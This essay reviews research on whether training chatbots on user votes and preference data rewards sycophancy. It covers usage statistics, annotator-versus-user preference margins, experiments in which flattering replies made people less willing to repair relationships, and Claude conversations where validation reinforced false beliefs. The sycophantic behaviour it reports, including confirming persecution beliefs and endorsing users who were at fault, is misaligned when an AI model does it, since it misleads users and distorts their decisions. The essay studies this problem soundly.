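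Newer figures show a similar pattern. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that practical guidance, writing and information-seeking are still the most common uses, and that outside work people mostly ask for information or clarification. In a separate paper on India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also called *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), personal use, which excludes work and coursework, made up between 55% and 64% of conversations in each country. Health and wellness was a major personal topic in all four, and self-reflection stood out in Brazil.

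About 40% of the 1.5 million consumer Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed, all from one week in December 2025, concerned software development. Users can usually check code, so this is considerable evidence against the premise. On ChatGPT, programming accounted for only 4.2% of messages, and technical help as a whole fell from 12% to about 5% in a year. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that much of the programming has moved to specialised tools outside the chat window. OpenAI's current usage data, *Signals individual data* (2026), leave out its coding product Codex and its business accounts, so they probably understate technical use. But thumbs votes in the ordinary ChatGPT window can only concern conversations held there, so the premise fits ChatGPT better than Claude.

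Messages about relationships and personal reflection can supply many votes even though they are only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. At June 2025 volumes, that share is about 50 million messages a day. If users voted on one in a thousand of the replies, OpenAI would collect as many votes on these topics in two days as Meta had hearts in its training set.

### Which conversations people rate

These shares describe all conversations, but the premise is about rated ones. If personal conversations made up 5% of use but people voted in them four times as often as in others, they would account for about 17% of the votes. The clustering of Meta's hearts suggests something like this happens, although Han and colleagues give no percentages by topic. People may well also use a heart where they wouldn't use a thumb.

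Software development was also the largest topic among the Claude interactions that users rated, but its share fell over the period, while the shares of several personal topics, including relationships and mental health, rose. This may be because better models gave programmers fewer failures to complain about, as Sharma and colleagues suggest, or because different people started to vote. Sharma and colleagues also warn that users may be most likely to rate conversations that went especially well or badly.

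We can't yet tell whether Claude's users vote more readily in personal conversations than in technical ones. Sharma and colleagues sorted the rated interactions into finer categories than those used for general traffic, and the two samples come from different periods. A proper comparison would use one classifier for both rated conversations and all conversations from the same product and month, but no developer appears to have published one.

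A partial substitute exists for ChatGPT, where Chatterji and colleagues used a classifier to judge from the user's next message whether they were satisfied with the previous answer. In self-expression, which covers small talk, personal reflection and role play, good interactions outnumbered bad ones by more than seven to one. The ratio was 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for multimedia, such as requests for images. ChatGPT may be better at small talk than at programming, but part of the gap could arise because users spot a bad answer more easily when it is code, as the argument about votes would predict. The measure also misses users who disliked an answer and left without replying.

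### Feedback in the conversation itself

Users also give feedback in their own messages, which researchers can study in public chat logs. Two especially common collections are WildChat, from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their conversations, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, from a website where people try out and compare models. Neither group is typical of chatbot users. For instance, *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that self-expression made up 16.7% of the Australian conversations in WildChat, a larger share than in OpenAI's global data.

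In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the opening request in 109 logged conversations from LMSYS and WildChat. They counted praise as positive feedback. Negative feedback included pointing out an error, rephrasing the request and asking for something the answer had left out. In the LMSYS conversations, 58% of users' second messages contained feedback, rising to 96% from the fifth message on. In WildChat, the share was already 88% at the second message. Nearly all the feedback was negative.

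These percentages probably overstate how common feedback is, because the sample is small and rephrasing a request doesn't always mean the answer was bad. *WildReward* (2026) applied a stricter standard to 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and found that 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive.

Complaints therefore outnumbered praise by 17 to one in those messages, while thumbs-up outnumbered thumbs-down by about four to one on Claude. The products and users differ, and so does the purpose of the feedback. Users who want a better answer have to explain what was wrong with the last one. Satisfied users don't need to write anything, and a thumbs-up may be the easiest way for them to say thanks. Votes and written feedback may therefore come from different moments, even in the same conversation.

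Less is known about conversation length. WildChat conversations tend to be longer than LMSYS ones, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how long rated conversations typically are or when people vote during them. Length matters because a long conversation gives the model more information about the user. In one group of conversations, among the most worrying in Claude's general traffic, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them, typically over 30 to 50 exchanges or more.

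Researchers disagree about how useful natural feedback is for training. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) is optimistic, and trained models towards answers that users had praised and away from those they had criticised. Liu and colleagues found that this kind of training can make a model worse. Some of the praise in the LMSYS logs came from users who were trying to get a model to ignore its safety rules and congratulated it when it complied. *WildReward* describes the reverse problem, in which users criticised a model for correctly refusing a sensitive request. Finding the feedback automatically is also difficult. Given whole conversations, GPT-4o-mini caught only about 36% of the feedback that Liu and colleagues had marked by hand.

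They then tested whether the content of a complaint could help improve answers. A stronger model rewrote answers that had drawn negative feedback, either with the user's complaint or from the original request alone, and a reward model compared the two versions. On the LMSYS data, when the reward model was given the complaint, it preferred each version about equally often, but when it wasn't, it preferred the one written without the complaint 81% of the time. Training on the complaints improved performance on a test of short questions but not on one with longer, more complex tasks.

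One reading is that a complaint is a good guide to what one person wanted, but not to what makes an answer better in general. A thumbs-down is a weaker guide still, because it doesn't show what the person wanted instead.

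## Whether users reward agreement more than annotators do

Preference data do show what a person wanted instead, because each record holds both the chosen answer and the rejected one. Researchers have used such data to test the first half of the argument's fourth premise, that people approve of answers endorsing the user's view whether or not the user is right. For years they studied mainly annotators, but in October 2026 Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared annotators with people judging answers to their own messages.

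### What annotators rewarded

The history starts with Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers hired by Anthropic had picked the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression then estimated how much each feature counted:

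$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23}\alpha_i\,\phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they don't differ. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how strongly that feature affects the choice. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices not used to fit it, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

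Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer annotators preferred, but truthfulness also helped an answer win. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, so between two otherwise equal answers, the more agreeable one might win 56 times in 100. The regression also gives agreement the same weight in every case, so we can't tell from it whether annotators liked agreement as much when the user was wrong.

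In a second experiment, crowdworkers judged answers to 266 misconceptions. For each one, they chose between an answer that explained the mistake and one that convincingly endorsed it. The crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues gave the same task to the reward model used to train Claude 2, which was trained partly on human choices. It scored the endorsement of a misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the endorsement scored higher only 45% of the time, even on the hardest misconceptions. The apparent preference for agreement may therefore come partly from lower scores for curt answers. The endorsements were also hard to beat, because each was the best of 4,096 attempts.

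Personal advice is harder to study because there is often no fact to check. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for advice in three preference datasets. The preferred answers had more emotional validation and more indirect language than the rejected ones, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the situation, which is the measure that comes closest to endorsing a mistaken view. The validation result is ambiguous because, as *FIGS* (2026) points out, the test counts any acknowledgement of the user's feelings, even one that opens a correct and independent reply. People who chose such answers may simply have been rewarding kindness.

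Most specialists nevertheless attribute sycophancy to human preferences. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed 106 researchers in this and related fields for *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (2026). About 89% agreed that training on human feedback or preferences is the primary cause of sycophancy, and 75% agreed that users prefer sycophantic answers.

More recent evidence casts some doubt on the first of these beliefs. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training. On average, the models were about as sycophantic at the end of training as they were before the preference stage, when they had learned only from raw text and example answers. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. A chatbot's flattery is therefore no longer safe evidence that people rewarded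 flattery. But all three families learned from prepared pairs of answers, so thumbs votes could still have a larger effect.

### Telling deserved agreement from undeserved

Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a language-model grader that separates deserved from undeserved agreement by labelling the validity of the user's claims before it judges the answer. It also rates each answer's agreeability on a seven-step scale, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. Failing to mention a relevant concern scores 4, which is on the agreeable side of neutral.

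In one worked example, a tenant's daughter developed breathing problems after the landlord ignored black mould for six months. The tenant plans to open several accounts and wreck the landlord's ratings. One answer sympathises and says that posting across platforms would only be sharing what happened. It is placed at the top of the scale. Another answer is just as sympathetic but distinguishes an honest review from a set of fake ones, and counts as a strong challenge.

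To see which kind of answer people favour, the researchers calculated a win-loss margin:

$$\Delta = \Pr(S^{+} > S^{-}) - \Pr(S^{+} < S^{-})$$

$S^{+}$ is the agreeability score of the answer a person chose, and $S^{-}$ is the score of the answer they rejected. If the chosen answer is more agreeable in 30% of pairs, less agreeable in 20% and equally agreeable in the rest, the margin is 30 − 20 = +10 percentage points.

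They applied this to three datasets, keeping only exchanges in which the user had made at least one claim, which left 41,783 graded instances. Chatbot Arena is a public website whose visitors write a message, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for one. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose replies as if they had written the request themselves. In Community Alignment, paid annotators in five countries gave their "genuine opinions". They chose among four answers at a time, and the researchers split each set of four into pairs.

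### Real users against two groups of annotators

| | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Visitors to the site | Crowdworkers playing the user | Annotators in five countries |
| Pairs of answers | 12,759 | 18,060 | 32,891 |
| Chosen answer more agreeable | 28.4% | 35.5% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 51.8% | 39.6% | 69.8% |
| Chosen answer less agreeable | 19.8% | 24.9% | 14.3% |
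| **Overall margin** | **+8.6** | **+10.6** | **+1.5** |
| Valid factual claims | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |
| Low-stakes claims | +7.8 | +12.5 | +1.0 |
| High-stakes claims | +16.3 | +2.9 | +1.8 |

The overall margins don't suggest that users favor agreement more than annotators do. The crowdworkers' margin is slightly larger than that of Arena's visitors, and the difference comes from ties. Among pairs that differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in both datasets, compared with 52% in Community Alignment.

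Much of the favoured agreement was also deserved. On valid factual claims, users and crowdworkers favoured agreement by almost identical margins of about 14 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also looked at pairs in which exactly one answer agreed when it should not have, and found that this answer won about 55% of the time in Chatbot Arena, 58% in HH-RLHF and 50% in Community Alignment. Across all topics combined, users rewarded undeserved agreement only a little, and no more than the crowdworkers did.

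Arena's visitors reacted much more strongly to the opposite mistake, in which an answer strongly disputes a valid claim. When exactly one of the two answers did this, it lost 74% of the time, compared with 59% in HH-RLHF. This may be because users know their own situation better than a stranger does, in which case it is an advantage of asking them. A developer who trained on these choices would also be penalising unfair criticism more heavily than unearned praise.

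The results differ for moral and interpersonal claims, such as the tenant's view of what the landlord deserves. When the exchange contained an invalid claim, users favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points and crowdworkers by 3.4, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. This is the clearest sign in the data that people judging answers to their own messages reward undeserved agreement more than annotators do, and it appears in the kind of conversation where this was expected.

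The comparison by stakes, meaning how consequential the user's claim is, supports the same conclusion. The margin in favor of agreement doubled among users from low-stakes to high-stakes claims, but nearly vanished among crowdworkers. One explanation is that someone who is only playing the user loses nothing when a response is cautious, while a person with a real decision to make hopes for reassurance. But some of the high-stakes claims are valid, and the topics probably differ too, so part of the change may reflect agreement that users were right to want.

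Other comparisons fit this reading less well. The grader also rated how open each user seemed to criticism. When users invited criticism and made invalid claims, Chatbot Arena's visitors preferred the less agreeable answer by 3.5 points, while the crowdworkers still preferred the more agreeable one by 6.7. Users who ask for criticism may well reward it. The margins favoring agreement were much larger when users seemed closed to criticism, and Chatbot Arena had the largest share of such users.

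The writer with the short story is closest to another category, claims about the user's own work or actions that nobody else can verify. Users and crowdworkers were again similar here, with margins of +7.9 for users and +8.6 for crowdworkers, while the margin in Community Alignment was −1.5. Whether users reward agreement more than annotators do therefore depends a good deal on which annotators are meant. Crowdworkers asked to imagine themselves as the user behaved much like users on most topics, but the Community Alignment annotators, who came from five countries, behaved like neither group.

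Community Alignment's near-zero margin could be misleading because it averages preferences that run in opposite directions. Among its annotators in the United States, the margin was −14.2 for users' contested claims about themselves but +10.1 for invalid factual claims. These annotators were less accepting than average of users' self-assessments and more accepting of their factual errors.

### How much weight the comparison can bear

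The 23-point margin may be imprecise, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported any category with more than 100 comparisons. In a category barely that large, the margin of error would be about 14 points either way. Each exchange also gets the label of its worst claim and can count under several topics, so the invalid claim may not be the moral one. For example, an exchange in which a user complains about a sister and gets a date wrong could fall in this category.

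The grader is another source of error. In the validation test, whenever it disagreed with the majority of human judges, it had flagged agreement that they found acceptable. The researchers repeated the overall analysis with two other models as graders. Margins were positive in every dataset with all three graders, but with Claude 4.5 Sonnet the margin was larger for Chatbot Arena (+10.2) than for HH-RLHF (+7.1), reversing the original order. The claim that crowdworkers favour agreement slightly more than users therefore depends on the choice of grader. The researchers did not repeat the analysis for separate topics, so the 23-point figure comes from only one grader.

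The graders often disagreed about individual pairs. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was between 0.29 and 0.41 on which answer was more validating. Human experts also disagreed on a similar question in *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support. Two experts reached a kappa of 0.80 on how far a reply soothed the user but only 0.40 on how far it endorsed the user's view. Random grading errors would tend to shrink a real margin towards zero, so the weak overall preference for agreement could be somewhat stronger than it looks.

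Meta has trained a chatbot on its users' heart reactions, so it would benefit from a finding that human feedback is mostly not at fault. Three of the researchers also helped to create Community Alignment, the dataset with the best results. They have published their code, and their main results include the number least favorable to a company that learns from users, so there is no sign that they hid anything. A replication by people outside the industry would still be useful.

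The larger difficulty is that Arena votes differ from thumbs votes. Arena's visitors come to compare models, and many may be testing them with questions they don't care about. They also see two answers side by side. If one reply congratulates a writer and the other points out the repeated ending, the writer learns that there is something to fix and may vote for the criticism. A writer who sees only the congratulatory reply gets no such prompt to doubt the praise. Thumbs votes could therefore favour undeserved agreement more than Arena votes do. They could also favour it less, since a user who sees only the criticism has no more flattering reply to prefer.

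The margins are also not adjusted for other differences between the answers, which the 2023 regression tried to control for. The two answers in an Arena pair usually come from different models, and the more agreeable one may also have been clearer or more complete. The three datasets differ in their models and topics as well as in who chose between the answers. Isolating the effect of being the user would require an experiment that gave the same answers to users and annotators, which none of these studies did.

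### Whether people notice sycophancy

All of this work assumes that researchers, or their graders, can recognise sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object that the word describes an attempt to win a person's approval, yet none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive the model's answers. They identified five ways of measuring sycophancy, including giving the model a fictional user's biography and asking it "Are you sure?" They recommend a plainer term, such as "agreeableness bias", when researchers have examined only the model's answers.

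The objection is reasonable, because researchers don't agree on what "sycophancy" means either. Ye and colleagues asked experts to rate 24 behaviours from highly non-sycophantic to highly sycophantic. The average ratings were stable, but any two experts often disagreed. They readily recognised unwarranted praise as sycophantic, but rated subtler behaviour towards the person, such as a deferential tone, close to neutral. Google's Gemini came out at opposite ends of the rankings from two tests of sycophancy, because one measures whether a model gives in to factual objections and the other measures how it handles personal advice.

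The objection matters less for the argument about votes, however, because a reward model learns from whatever responses people choose, whether or not they would call them sycophantic. Agreement that wins votes because users don't notice it is worse for the developer than agreement they notice and enjoy. Users' perceptions do matter for predicting which kinds of agreement will win votes.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) provides part of the answer. Across three studies, 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot's behaviour. In the two studies that used chatbots instructed to flatter or to challenge the user, readers easily told the two kinds apart. The ratings separated into three components: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement about the conversation.

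Readers trusted a chatbot less when they found it obsequious, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.34 in the two studies, and were less inclined to use it. Excitement was associated with more trust. Uncritical agreement made almost no difference to trust or to willingness to use the chatbot. People seem to dislike a chatbot fawning over them, or at least over someone else, but not to mind one that never questions what the user says. Votes might therefore discourage the most blatant flattery but not quiet agreement.

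These readers, like annotators, were judging other people's conversations. The participants in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* had their own conversations, either discussing policy or getting feedback on emails they had written. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four versions of the same model. One put accuracy ahead of agreement and was instructed to stay respectful, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and the fourth was the default.

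Participants rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the default. They rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the default. With about 50 people per version in each study, a modest advantage could have gone undetected. But the default was already fairly sycophantic. It agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on one test, compared with 55% for the accurate version and 90% for the most sycophantic one. If thumbs-up votes follow the same pattern, a developer would gain few by making such a model more flattering and could lose many by making it less flattering.

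## Whether users approve of answers that distort their judgement

Part of the argument about votes is that users approve of answers that shift their views, whether or not the shift is justified. To test this, researchers have to measure an answer's influence and people's approval of it in the same study, because a low rating for an accurate chatbot doesn't show that a flattering one changes what people think.

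Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this question in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. The experiments dealt with quarrels between friends, partners and relatives, which rarely have a checkable answer. The researchers registered their analysis plans in advance, which limits their ability to pick out favourable results afterwards.

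### Influence and approval in the same experiment

In the first two experiments, participants imagined being the person at the centre of one of four disputes from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers decide who was at fault. In all four, the forum had decided against the poster, while GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Participants did not know the forum's verdict. Each read one reply, chosen at random, that either defended what the person had done or explained why it was wrong.

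Participants then wrote a message to the other party and rated how much they had been in the right. They also rated their willingness to repair the relationship by apologising, doing something to make things better or changing something about themselves. Finally, they rated the reply. The first experiment also varied the reply's tone between warm and machine-like. In the second, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply, although an AI had written every reply.

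In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot was GPT-4o, instructed to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Both instructions appear in the preprint of the same paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after a sycophantic reply than after a critical one. The scales ran from 1 to 7, except the trust scales, which ran from 0 to 7.

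| | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
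| Intention to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Sycophantic replies had large effects on judgement. In the first experiment, participants rated their own conduct 62% higher after a sycophantic reply than after a critical one, which implies averages of about 5.3 and 3.3. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so the typical participant felt somewhat in the right after a sycophantic reply and somewhat in the wrong after a critical one. In their messages to the other party, about 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, but only 50% did after a sycophantic one.

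The effects on approval are smaller but consistent. Participants rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They judged a single reply, whereas Chatbot Arena users choose between two, so these experiments are closer to thumbs voting.

The imagined disputes test the claim about merit more directly, because they have an independent standard in the forum's verdict. If the forum was right, participants preferred the reply with the worse judgement. In the earlier formula for the chance of a thumbs-up, this means the gain from endorsement ($b\,s$) was larger than the loss from lower quality ($a\,q$).

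No such standard exists for the real conflicts. Cheng and colleagues deliberately asked for ambiguous ones, such as leaving someone out or getting involved in someone else's business, and nobody judged who had been at fault. Some participants had presumably behaved well, so for them the supportive chatbot was correct and the critical one was unfair. The live chats therefore show that endorsement influences and pleases people with a real stake in the answer, but not that it was undeserved. The evidence for that comes from participants who only imagined the conflict.

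### Liking support or disliking criticism

Every participant got either support or disapproval, so the differences in the table may reflect people liking being told they were right or disliking being told their behaviour was unacceptable. The same goes for the change in judgement. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a neutral condition and explain that people often read neutral replies as approval.

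*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* suggests that dislike of criticism explains much of the gap in approval, because people marked the accurate chatbot down without marking the sycophantic ones up. Like the default chatbot in that study, the commercial models of 2025 were already rather agreeable. When Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the conversations from the live chats, both models endorsed the users' actions at rates much closer to the sycophantic chatbot's than to the critical one's. Their experiment is therefore best read as a comparison between a fairly ordinary chatbot of that year and an unusually stern one.

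Approval is also a poor measure of influence. Participants who believed a person had written the reply rated its quality 0.64 points higher and trusted the adviser's integrity 1.09 points more than those who believed an AI had written it. Yet the sycophantic reply changed both groups' judgement by about the same amount. Tone made no detectable difference to judgement either. If a developer labelled answers more clearly as AI-written, or made them less chatty, and then received fewer thumbs-up, the drop would not show that the answers had become less influential.

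### Whether people notice

Stanford (2026) reports that users could not tell when a chatbot was being overly agreeable, and suggests that this may be partly because the models rarely wrote that a user was "right". When one user asked whether it was wrong to have spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed, the model called the behaviour "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

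There is only limited evidence that users overlook a chatbot's bias in their favour. In the live-chat experiment, 7% of participants who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who had talked to the critical one. Participants made these remarks unprompted, so some who thought the chatbot biased may not have mentioned it. Readers in the study by Rehani and colleagues easily told flattering chatbots from challenging ones, but they were reading other people's conversations, and bias in one's own favour may be harder to see.

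Users probably find it even harder to notice what a reply leaves out. The sycophantic chatbot raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, far less often than the critical one. A user can check what a reply contains but may never think of the sister's side of the argument if the chatbot doesn't mention it. In the second experiment, sycophancy had a stronger influence on participants who saw the adviser as more objective.

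Fortune (2026) reports that Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, said sycophantic answers affect even people who recognise them as sycophantic.

### What "49% more often" means

The paper's most quoted figure comes from a separate comparison of 11 models with human advice-givers. Cheng and colleagues write that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The wording could mean either a relative increase of 49% or a gap of 49 percentage points.

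The "48%" appears to mean percentage points. On 3,027 general requests for advice, humans affirmed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so "48%" more. A relative increase of 48% would put the models at about 58%. But the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human figure, and The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reads these labels as gaps of 38 to 55 percentage points. That puts the models' average at about 87%, more than twice the human rate. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum had blamed the person asking, the models affirmed the person's actions 51% of the time, and the human figure was zero by definition. A relative increase from zero is undefined, so an average that includes these posts has to be in percentage points.

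The rate is based only on replies that clearly affirmed or clearly rejected what the user had done, which for the median model were 885 of the 3,027 advice replies. In the preprint, when the researchers calculated clear affirmations as a share of all replies, two of the 11 models affirmed users less often than humans did. Most of the models still sided with users more than people did, but the size of the gap depends on how one treats replies without a clear position.

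In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), a comment in *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University argued that the popular online comments and expert advice used as the human comparison may not reflect how people talk in real life, where they also flatter one another (quoted in Simanaitis, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, 2026). Meng accepted that the experiments establish a causal effect and called sycophancy a predictable by-product of training on user preferences, but added that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

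Cheng and colleagues replied, under the same title, that the right comparison depends on the chatbot's role. They had compared chatbots with strangers who had no stake in the dispute because many users expect a neutral outside opinion, and they got similar results when they used crowdworkers' judgements instead. They left open whether the judgements of friends and relatives would be closer to the chatbots' or further away.

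The reply seems fair, and the objection does little to weaken the argument about votes. A friend might well flatter the short-story writer as much as a chatbot does. But the experiments compare two responses to the same dispute, so their results on influence and approval don't depend on how often humans flatter.

### Thumbs votes on conversations that could distort judgement

The best evidence on actual votes comes from the rated Claude interactions described earlier. Sharma and colleagues looked among them for conversations that could distort a user's judgement in one of three ways.

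- **Reality distortion potential:** the conversation could lead the user to false beliefs. For example, Claude tells the writer that publishers will certainly accept a story with an obvious flaw.
- **Value judgement distortion potential:** the user hands moral judgements to Claude. The writer asks whether a friend who criticised the story is a bad person, and Claude declares the friend "toxic".
- **Action distortion potential:** the user hands over decisions or actions that ought to reflect their own values. Claude writes a message ending the friendship, and the writer sends it unchanged.

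A classifier based on Claude Opus 4.5 rated each kind of distortion potential as absent, mild, moderate or severe. Reality distortion potential is moderate if Claude supports questionable beliefs and severe if it confirms delusions or makes things up. Anthropic estimates that, in ordinary use, severe cases occur in about one conversation in 1,300 for reality, one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe cases are much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8% for the three kinds together.

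Users gave a thumbs-up to rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more often than the 79.8% average, for all three kinds of distortion. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so it isn't just a result of people voting more generously in personal conversations than in technical ones.

Some of these thumbs-up may have been reasonable. Two of the three kinds involve delegation, and people often have good reasons to delegate. Someone who struggles with words may be grateful for a well-drafted apology and endorse every line of it. Sharma and colleagues say that the votes may reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Reality distortion is a better test of whether users reward error, because a false belief is a failure even if the user is content with it. It most often came from sycophantic validation and rarely from outright fabrication.

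### Errors that voters don't notice

The share of thumbs-up was above average even when users appeared to have actually adopted false beliefs because of Claude, but it was well below average when there were signs that their actions or value judgements had been distorted.

Regret seems to explain the difference. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me". Users who had adopted a false belief mostly kept believing it. Some of them had cancelled subscriptions, confronted people or ended relationships because of it, and still had no complaint about the conversation.

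The method itself produces part of this contrast. The classifier counted an action as distorted only if the user expressed regret and connected it to Claude, and people who regret following advice are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. The signs of a false belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which usually come from satisfied users. The figures therefore don't show how all users vote after a bad outcome. Someone who regrets a message a week later may never reopen the conversation, and an earlier thumbs-up would stay in the data. The value-judgement figure may also rest on few cases, since the researchers found none in their sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations.

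What the contrast does support is that votes follow the user's own view of what happened. A thumbs-down for a bad answer requires the user to notice the problem, and to notice it before voting. Suppose a flattering answer contains an error that users notice with probability $d$. It gets a thumbs-up from a share $u$ of voters who miss the error and a smaller share $\ell$ of those who notice it. An accurate but less welcome answer gets a thumbs-up from a share $g$. The flawed answer then does better whenever

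$$(1-d)\,u + d\,\ell > g, \qquad\text{that is, whenever}\qquad d < \frac{u-g}{u-\ell}$$

With invented values of 90% for $u$, 20% for $\ell$ and 80% for $g$, votes favour the flawed answer if fewer than one voter in seven notices the error. Collecting more votes doesn't help, because it only measures the same misleading difference more precisely. For code, $d$ may be close to 1. But a user who wrongly comes to believe that a partner is secretly hostile, or that a story is ready to send out, may not discover the mistake for months, if ever.

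### How far the votes can be trusted

Each vote in the Claude study applies to a whole conversation, so a thumbs-up may be for something unrelated to the distortion. Users also never saw an alternative answer, so Sharma and colleagues can't say whether someone who gave a thumbs-up to an answer confirming their suspicions would have been just as happy with a balanced one. The users in these conversations were usually asking for validation or a verdict, and they may tend to give a thumbs-up whatever the answer.

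The experiments by Cheng and colleagues fill this gap because they randomly assigned similar people to receive different replies. The Claude votes come from real users with their own problems rather than imagined disputes. The two studies have different weaknesses, but their results point in the same direction.

The timing of the votes is another concern. The share of thumbs-up on Claude rose from about 73–76% in late 2024 to roughly 83% from June 2025 onwards. Conversations with distortion potential also became more common among rated conversations, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues compared their approval with a single average for the whole period, which favoured later conversations. If all the conversations with distortion potential dated from June 2025 or later, timing alone would put them about three points above average. Timing could therefore explain a small excess of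 thumbs-up, but not the low approval of conversations that users regretted.

The labels are also imperfect. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. It counts "mild" and "moderate" as a match, and the main result depends on the distinction between them. Random errors are unlikely to have created the difference, but mislabelling warm, grateful conversations as distorting could have.

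According to *When AI Colludes*, the study shows that current feedback systems reward some conversations that may distort a user's view of reality, but it doesn't prove that users were misled. This interpretation seems right for the votes on distortion potential. The conversations in which users acted on conspiracy theories are stronger evidence of harm, but there are far fewer of them.

### A reward model with no clear preference

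If users reward such answers, a reward model trained on human preferences might too. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations, each ending in a message that invited a distorting answer, such as a conspiracy theory to confirm or a request to be told what to do. They kept the 360 that most reliably drew such answers from a smaller model instructed to validate everything.

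Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and Opus 4.5 labelled whether each answer supported a distortion. The researchers used the reward model to select the best of $N$ answers, for values of $N$ up to 32. A larger $N$ selects more strongly for answers the reward model scores highly, much as more training would, so any preference in the reward model should become more visible.

For comparison, they included one selector that avoided distorting answers whenever it could and another that always looked for them. If a share $p$ of the answers to a prompt are distorting, the chance that the selected answer is distorting is roughly

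$$p^N \;\text{ (avoiding)}, \qquad p \;\text{ (indifferent)}, \qquad 1-(1-p)^N \;\text{ (seeking)}$$

If $p$, the share of answers that distort judgement, is 30% (an invented figure), a selector choosing from four answers would pick a distorting one about 1% of the time if it avoided them whenever possible, 30% if it ignored distortion, and 76% if it picked them whenever possible. The real reward model behaved much like the selector that ignored distortion. Taking its highest-scoring answer from a larger set barely changed the share of distorting answers.

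This result is better than one would expect from the votes, and it suggests that a developer can train a reward model without reproducing the voters' apparent preference for these answers. But if Sonnet 4.5 tended to give distorting answers, using this reward model to select among them would leave that tendency roughly unchanged.

The result could also be flat because opposing preferences cancel out. A reward model might score false claims lower and ready-made scripts for difficult messages higher, leaving the average over all 360 prompts almost unchanged. Noisy labels could also have hidden a modest preference. Opus 4.5 sometimes gave different labels to answers with no apparent difference, or labelled identical advice harmless because it ended with a phrase like "but you know best".

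The reward model also was not trained on thumbs votes alone. It was trained for honesty and harmlessness too, which may have offset any preference in the human feedback for answers that distort users' judgement. Researchers would have to train a model on votes alone to find out their effect.

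## What training on user votes does to a model

No developer of a major chatbot appears to have published a test in which user votes were the whole reward, but Meta has come close enough to be informative. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much weight the training gave to hearts from users, then had Meta AI users talk to them.

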